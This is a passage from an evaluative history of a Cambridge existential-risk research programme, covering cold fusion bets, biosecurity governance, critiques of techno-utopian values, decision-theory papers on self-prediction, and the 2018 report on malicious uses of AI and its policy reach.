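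Price's own judgement of cold fusion has a poor record so far. In 2015 he wrote hopefully about Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working reactor. Price then bet several critics, at long odds, that either Rossi or a Californian company called Brillouin Energy would have fairly convincing evidence within three years. Three physicists judged the bets in 2019, and Price lost. By then he accepted that there was evidence of dishonesty in Rossi's dealings with his American backer. Also in 2019, researchers with $10 million from Google reported that they had found no sign of cold fusion, though they thought the search had been worthwhile.

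There is some evidence on the other side. In 2004 the US Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to assess the evidence for nuclear reactions at low energies, and a third found it at least somewhat convincing. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, point to recent government funding in the United States and the European Union. They argue that most of the failed experiments in 1989 were not real replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published enough detail for anyone to copy their work. They also criticise a 1989 Department of Energy panel for concluding that there was no convincing evidence for a useful effect. With so much at stake, they say, the panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against one.

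Some of this is persuasive, but the same panel was sympathetic to modest funding for careful experiments, which hardly amounts to a taboo. New funding shows that attitudes have softened, but it doesn't show that fusion occurs. Messinger and colleagues also have a stake in the outcome, since some of them work in the field, and they openly call their history "partial", meaning both incomplete and biased.

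The larger difficulty is that people could make the same argument for many other claims. Inventors of perpetual motion machines also promise abundant energy. Most fringe claims are false, as CSER conceded in its application to the Templeton foundation, and scientists cannot investigate them all. If a bigger prize always justifies a lower bar, Price's principle leads to the problem of Pascal's mugger, where a large enough promised reward justifies taking even a wildly improbable claim seriously. He avoids this by suggesting that a claim with a 5 per cent chance of being true clearly deserves attention. But his critics already accepted the principle and thought that cold fusion fell far below any sensible bar. Price complained that they had not studied the evidence, though studying it would have taken the time they were trying to save.

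False alarms can also do harm. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. This maverick's warning of a serious danger got plenty of attention, but it was wrong, and many parents stopped vaccinating their children. Price also makes a more modest proposal, that a few researchers should be able to examine an unlikely claim without ruining their careers. This is easier to defend because it would take few resources and wouldn't require everyone else to listen.

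In 2023 Price applied the principle to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI was already causing. He and Matthew Connelly, then CSER's director, called this irresponsible in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). Price expanded the argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023). He took commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in every 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from a technology that might kill everyone. He argued that anyone who sets the danger aside must therefore be extremely sure that it is not real, and that the editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be that sure.

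The editorial argued in part that talk of doomsday draws attention away from present problems. Price answered that people can worry about both and that regulators will have to deal with both, although he accepted that limited time and money force choices. His case is much stronger for AI risk than it was for cold fusion, because many leading AI scientists were giving the warning themselves. For the same reason, AI risk is a poor example of a reputation trap, and by then the subject had reached the White House and Downing Street.

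### When the scientists are the source of the risk

Research itself can be dangerous. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Biologists call this "gain of function" research because the virus gains an ability. An American advisory board asked the teams to leave out important details, then dropped the request after they revised their papers, and both papers appeared in 2012.

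Catherine Rhodes, the programme's manager, used this case to examine scientific freedom and the responsibilities that come with it. Publication could help health agencies recognise dangerous mutations in wild birds, but it could also help someone make a weapon. The argument about publication also came late, because the viruses already existed when the board saw the papers and could have been released by accident. Funders and universities could have weighed that risk before the experiments began.

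Lalitha Sundaram, who worked on biological risk at CSER, thinks discussions of science governance too often offer a choice between leaving scientists alone and controlling them from above. In *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (2023), she also counts training, laboratory habits, professional codes and pressure from colleagues as governance. Her best-known example is the 1975 Asilomar conference in California. Molecular biologists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and they voluntarily put off some experiments until they could meet and agree on safety rules. As far as anyone knows, they kept to the pause. Their rules later became the basis for much American regulation.

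She treats Asilomar as an imperfect model. About 150 molecular biologists attended, with a few lawyers and one bioethicist, and the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. The scientists may also have wanted to prevent outsiders from imposing stricter rules.

Sundaram studied do-it-yourself biology, in which people run experiments outside universities and companies. Some researchers on existential risk fear that a lone amateur will engineer a pathogen. In her interviews she found that many community laboratories screen new members and require them to work in groups and agree to a code of ethics. This is reassuring about people who join such laboratories, but less so about someone working alone, who has no colleagues to notice what they are doing. She recommends teaching existential risk to science students and involving more working scientists in treaty meetings, but points out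 that a PhD student who is worried about a project depends heavily on the supervisor who chose it.

If self-government fails, the law has to determine who pays for the damage. Julius Weitzdörfer, the programme's lawyer, had studied this question after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. Under a 1961 Japanese law, the operator of a nuclear plant must pay for all the damage from an accident, even if it was not at fault. The law required the operator, TEPCO, to hold cover of only 120 billion yen for the site, and claims soon reached trillions. TEPCO could keep paying them only with public money, through a fund the government had to set up.

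A company that cannot pay for the worst accident has too little financial reason to prevent it, and the problem grows with the size of the disaster. As Sundaram observes, no insurer could pay out after human extinction. Law can reduce risks on that scale only beforehand, through licences, inspections and limits on what people may do.

### A narrow set of values?

Rules of this kind aim to make the future safer by restricting what people may do, but people disagree about which futures justify such restrictions. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp argue that research on existential risk has obscured this disagreement. They say the field's most influential work takes a "techno-utopian approach", which holds that technology should let people become something better than human, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, and that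 the distant future can matter more than the present.

These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk to include a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By his definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, like extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They note that even among philosophers, fewer than a quarter in one survey held the broad family of views that includes utilitarianism.

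Cremer and Kemp also fear that the remedies could be dangerous, because people who believe everything is at stake may accept extreme measures, such as the worldwide surveillance Bostrom has discussed as a defence against destructive technologies. They want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of which futures are good, set a minimum level of plausibility for the risks they study, and give the public more say over policy.

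Defenders reply that almost any moral view condemns human extinction. Cremer and Kemp agree, but deny that this supports the stronger claim that the far future should dominate our decisions. Another reply doesn't depend on the far future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Cutting the chance that everyone dies by one in a thousand saves, on average, 8 million people alive today. This is a good answer where the risk is large enough to estimate, but it doesn't help with the very small probabilities that the evaluation strand set out to study.

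The charge of narrow values applies only weakly to the programme. Its researchers mostly worried about extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and Beard and Kaczmarek's social contract was an alternative to adding up well-being. Cremer and Kemp list Avin's classification among the few attempts at a different framework, but object that it ignores the risks created by people's responses. Kemp had worked on the programme's foresight strand, and his paper with Cremer was reprinted in 2024 in an anthology that Beard co-edited, so CSER evidently did not regard the criticism as an outside attack.

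The complaint about who gets to decide is harder to answer. CSER belongs to an elite university, a technology millionaire helped to found it, and Elon Musk sat on its advisory board. The programme consulted specialists for its two horizon scans, and recruited them from six continents for the second. It did not ask the public in either scan which risks they would accept in return for a technology's benefits.

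## What did it do on artificial intelligence, and whom did it reach?

The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded the programme partly because of the danger that AI might escape human control, but its money supported only a small part of CSER's work on AI. In an interview for the foundation in about 2017, Ó hÉigeartaigh said the grant paid for five postdocs, whose subjects included decision theory for AI. Other funders paid for CSER's researcher on AI policy.

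Only one of the eight outputs that the Templeton foundation lists is mainly about AI. Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021) wrote *Editorial to “Decision theory and the future of AI”*, a two-page introduction to a special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*. They credited the Templeton grant by number, along with the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. The two papers on deliberation contain much more argument, but machines appear in them mainly as illustrations.

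### A second centre for AI

Much of the AI research went to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a new centre spun off from CSER. CFI began with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust for a decade of research, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*. At the exchange rate of the time, that was more than five times the Templeton grant, and all of it was for AI. In summer 2016 CSER described CFI as a "major side project". CFI was to open that October, with partners in Oxford, London and Berkeley.

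Price became CFI's academic director and stayed until October 2021, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Huw Price*. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* lists autonomous weapons, trust and transparency, and "policy and responsible innovation" among CFI's first seven projects. Responsible innovation was also a strand of the Templeton programme, but CFI had more money to study it.

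CFI's scope was broader than risk. Price told the Templeton interviewer that people who design a self-driving car know they want it to get safely from A to B. People also want AI in general to be safe, he said, but nobody has worked out what the destination is.

Many researchers belonged to both CSER and CFI, so an affiliation rarely shows who funded a piece of work. For example, Liu and Price listed CFI as their affiliation in the editorial that credits the Templeton grant.

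### Can an agent predict its own choice?

In two papers, both with Templeton support, Liu and Price defended a version of the view that people cannot hold credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) about what they will choose while they are still deciding. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held this view, which Levi called "deliberation crowds out prediction". For example, a friend who knows a woman well might put the chance that she will choose red wine over white at 70 per cent, but on this view she cannot assign such a probability herself while she is still making up her mind.

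Decision theorists measure how strongly people believe something by the bets they will accept on it, a method the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in the 1920s. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show that this method fails when the bet is about a choice the person is now making.

Someone might offer the woman a bet on a fair coin that wins her £10 on heads and loses her £6 on tails. On average it is worth £2 to her (half of £10 minus half of £6). To find out how likely she thinks she is to accept, a researcher offers a side bet that pays her £5 if she takes the coin bet and costs her £5 if she doesn't. Taking both bets is worth £7, compared with £2 for the coin bet alone, a £5 loss for the side bet alone, and nothing for refusing both. She should therefore take both, however likely she thought she was to accept the coin bet. The researcher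 learns nothing about her credence, because the side bet has become a £5 reward for taking the coin bet.

This shows only that bets cannot measure her credence, not that she has none. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) therefore adds an argument from the philosopher Richard Moran. A man who wonders whether he believes it is raining usually looks out of the window rather than examining his own mind. Similarly, people normally find out what they are about to do by deciding what to do. Liu and Price imagine a landlady who asks a guest whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. While he is still deciding, the second question is the same as the first. He could answer it from his record of past breakfasts, but then he would be forecasting rather than deciding.

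Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, objects that gaps in people's credences would cause serious problems. Anyone should accept a free ticket that pays $1,000,000 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. But if the event has no probability, the ticket has no expected value, so the usual theory gives no reason to accept it. One gap would also lead to others. A man choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq may know that his wife will worry only if he picks Iraq. If he can have no credence about his choice, he can have none about whether she will worry.

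It is also odd for a credence to vanish when deliberation starts and return when it ends, with no new evidence at either point. Hájek adds that people do seem to compare how likely they are to choose each option. A diner who is still deciding thinks she is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and much more likely to do either than to drink petrol.

Liu and Price answer with the example of Miss Marple, who was 75 per cent sure before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something important, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75 per cent sure, but she has not yet reached a new figure. They argue that such gaps are harmless and that deliberation is another case of a mind in the middle of an update. This accounts well for credences that vanish for a while. It is less convincing for the petrol example,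 since the diner seems quite sure that she won't drink it, though perhaps she isn't deliberating about petrol.

Liu and Price also concede that if the woman's phone keeps forecasting her choices, and we count the phone as part of the agent, then the agent does have a credence about what she will do. They think much of the dispute is about words, and suggest that it may seem intractable because "there is nothing of significance at stake". They do consider it important that "I will probably do this, so I should" is bad reasoning, but both sides mostly agree on that.

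Ó hÉigeartaigh told the Templeton interviewer that people might badly misjudge an advanced AI if they assumed it thought as they do. He hoped that formal models of choice would instead let researchers prove things about its behaviour. Liu and colleagues add that machine learning already influences news feeds, sentencing and parole, and that decision theory provides standards for judging such decisions.

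These are good reasons to study decision theory, but they give little support to this debate. The strongest version of Liu and Price's claim depends on a human idea of an agent as someone who takes responsibility for a choice. An engineer could easily give a machine one part that plans and another that forecasts what the planner will do, much like the woman and her phone. Whether a machine can predict its own choices therefore depends on its design, and Liu and Price do not say which design would be safer.

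The work did help to bring people together. Liu, Price and colleagues in Munich started a workshop series on decision theory and AI, which met in Cambridge in 2017, Munich in 2018 and Canberra in 2019. COVID-19 stopped a fourth meeting in Beijing. The first speakers included a researcher from Google DeepMind, according to PhilEvents' *Decision & AI 2017*. At the second workshop, one talk compared humans and machines in problems where someone has already predicted the agent's choice, according to the programme of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Such problems are closer to a practical concern for AI, because people can copy or inspect a program much more easily than a brain.

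### Malicious use, races and role-play

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), CSER's most prominent AI publication of these years, had a far more practical subject. It examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. Avin was joint lead author with Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The 26 authors included four people from CSER and several from OpenAI, among them Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. The Templeton foundation does not list the paper as an output of the grant.

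The project began with a workshop in Oxford in February 2017 for experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The group considered only technologies that existed, at least as early demonstrations, or that seemed plausible within five years. It left out accidents, mass unemployment and the danger that competing developers would neglect safety. The group relied on expert judgement, illustrated with invented scenarios, and did not estimate how likely each attack was.

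Brundage and colleagues argued mainly that AI would reduce the human labour that attacks require. A fraudulent email sent to a million people fools very few of them. A message written for one victim works better, but somebody has to research the victim and write it. If AI does that work, a criminal can send tailored messages to many people. More people can then carry out such attacks, more often and against more targets. Brundage and colleagues also expected new kinds of attack, such as impersonation with a synthetic voice or tampering with the data used to train an AI system. They thought attacks would become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

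"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" covered physical attacks, such as swarms of small drones, and political ones, such as mass surveillance and tailored propaganda. It did not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run. It recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers and that AI researchers consider misuse when choosing what to work on. It also recommended borrowing methods from computer security and bringing a wider range of people into the discussion.

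The report suggested, more controversially, that researchers might assess the risks of some work before publishing it, or restrict access to it. OpenAI did something similar in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because of concerns about misuse. Some of the people who wrote the report worked at OpenAI and may have influenced the decision, but they could have done so without writing the report.

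In another 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave of CFI and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered a danger that the malicious use group had set aside. They argued that talk of an AI race is risky even if nobody is yet racing, because it encourages governments and companies to cut corners on safety and see each other as enemies. An actual race would make both problems worse, and a winner might gain dangerous power over everyone else. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project instead. This is sensible advice about language, but it gives little help to a government that believes its rivals are already racing.

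CSER's list of publications includes a short article that the same two researchers wrote for *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. They argued that the split between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its distant future was a mistake, because the two sets of problems are connected.

Avin's 2019 paper *Exploring artificial intelligence futures*, reprinted in *An Anthology of Global Risk* in 2024, surveys tools for thinking about AI's future. He concluded that none can reliably predict what AI will do, but that some can reduce surprises and help people discuss which futures they want. He especially favoured realistic role-play, and by spring 2019 he had run more than a dozen scenario exercises, some with participants from leading AI laboratories. Such exercises can show people possibilities they had missed, but not how likely those possibilities are.

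Haydn Belfield, also of CSER, reviewed responsible innovation by the AI community from 2012 to 2022 for the programme's 2024 book. He had covered part of that period in a 2020 paper on activism by AI researchers and technology workers. He found some successes, such as the staff protests that led Google not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military. He thought these workers had unusual bargaining power because their skills were scarce, but might not keep it.

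### How two expectations have fared

Some of the attacks that Brundage and colleagues described happened well within the five years they considered. In 2019 criminals used a synthetic voice to trick the head of a British energy company into sending them about €220,000, according to the company's insurer. The group had named this kind of impersonation as a new threat.

The argument about cost depended on AI that could write messages tailored to a particular victim. Most people had no such tool until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than three months before the five years ended. Chatbots like it can turn a few details about someone into a fluent personal message in seconds, so that part of an attack now takes very little work. This supports the argument, but it doesn't show how many more attacks followed or whether defenders kept up. Because the group gave no probabilities, nobody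 can score its forecasts precisely.

The second expectation was about when machines would match the full range of human abilities. Ó hÉigeartaigh told the Templeton interviewer that "hardly anyone says less than 20 years" for true general AI, such as a Mars rover that could form and test its own hypotheses. He was reporting what experts had told him, and added that many thought it possible by mid-century. This understated how uncertain researchers were, even at the time. In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, AI researchers on average gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within nine years.

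Twenty years from the interview would be about 2037, so it is too early to call the experts wrong. But AI has progressed much faster than most people expected, and researchers have brought their forecasts forward. In 2016 the researchers in Grace's survey gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2061. When her team repeated the survey in 2023, the date was 2047. The heads of several leading AI companies expect general AI much sooner, so Ó hÉigeartaigh could not make the same remark today.

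### Two conferences and a journal issue

The programme also set out to build a community of researchers. The Templeton foundation helped to pay for the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk in 2016, according to CSER. The conference gave a day each to AI, the environment and bioengineering. The speakers included the AI researchers Toby Walsh and Victoria Krakovna, the climate physicist Tim Palmer, an executive from the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, and Zabta Shinwari, the head of the secretariat of Pakistan's Academy of Sciences. CSER asked them what people knew about each risk, what had happened when scientists tried to engage industry and governments, and where the field should put its effort next.

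CSER says the second conference, in April 2018, built on recommendations from the first. It paid more attention to difficulties shared by researchers on every risk. Two talks were about communicating risk and another was about discounting. Peter Ho, a former head of Singapore's civil service, spoke on "black elephants", obvious dangers that everyone ignores until they become a crisis. In their account of the conference, Beard and Rhodes stress practical challenges and the need to learn from other disciplines. CSER planned a third conference, "2020 Hindsight", for April 2020 but postponed it because of the pandemic.

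In 2018 Currie edited a special issue of the journal *Futures* with 15 papers, many of them from the first conference. Three were by CSER researchers, including the classification of catastrophes. Outside contributors' subjects included supervolcanoes, ecosystem collapse, chemical weapons and solar geoengineering. One paper, on "boring apocalypses", argued that researchers should study the weaknesses that leave societies exposed as well as dramatic hazards. The range is impressive, but none of the 12 outside papers was mainly about AI, which had taken up a third of the conference. AI researchers usually publish at their own conferences, and a paper in *Futures* would probably have done little for their careers.

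### Meetings and decisions

Another paper in the issue was followed by more visible political action. Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan compared institutions that represent future generations in countries such as Finland, Hungary and Wales, and recommended changes in Britain. With CSER's help, Cambridge students then started an All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. Such groups bring together interested members of both houses of Parliament but have no official power.

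Rees chaired a meeting of the group on making AI safe, where Avin, Nick Bostrom and a former White House technology official spoke, according to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*. Before COVID-19 appeared, the group also met to discuss whether Britain was ready for a pandemic. It later advised on a Future Generations Bill, which campaigners launched in Parliament in February 2020 but which did not become law.

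Most of the evidence about CSER's policy work comes from the reports it wrote for its own management board every six months or so. They describe meetings in detail but sometimes give CSER generous credit. In 2018 CSER wrote that it had supported the students who launched the parliamentary group, but by early 2020 it described the group as one that "CSER founded".

CSER's researchers took part in many meetings, often at a senior level. In May 2018, according to CSER, a joint team from CSER and CFI led one of four tracks at the United Nations' AI for Good summit, on trust in AI. CSER wrote that this let it shape which topics policymakers discussed. Avin presented the malicious use report to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, and to an American national laboratory. That September, CSER and CFI ran workshops on existential risk, foresight and AI with a unit of the Singaporean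 prime minister's office. None of these examples includes a decision that a government made differently as a result.

A United Nations panel on digital cooperation received more than 150 submissions and highlighted five at an online meeting, including CSER's on the international governance of AI. Belfield and Avin also commented on the European Union's draft ethics guidelines for AI. In its 2019 report, CSER claimed that this "helped influence" the guidelines, "affecting behaviour across Europe", but it did not identify any passage or behaviour that had changed as a result. Comparing the draft and final guidelines could test the first claim, though a matching change might have come from another of the many people who commented.

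The same report describes a clearer response to work on a subject far from AI. Ellen Quigley, whose post CSER funded jointly with Cambridge's business school, published a report criticising how newspapers and magazines rank business schools. Four days later the *Financial Times* announced a complete review of its method. Quigley was not the only influence, since two dozen business leaders had signed a letter to the newspaper in support, but people could at least connect a specific decision to her work.
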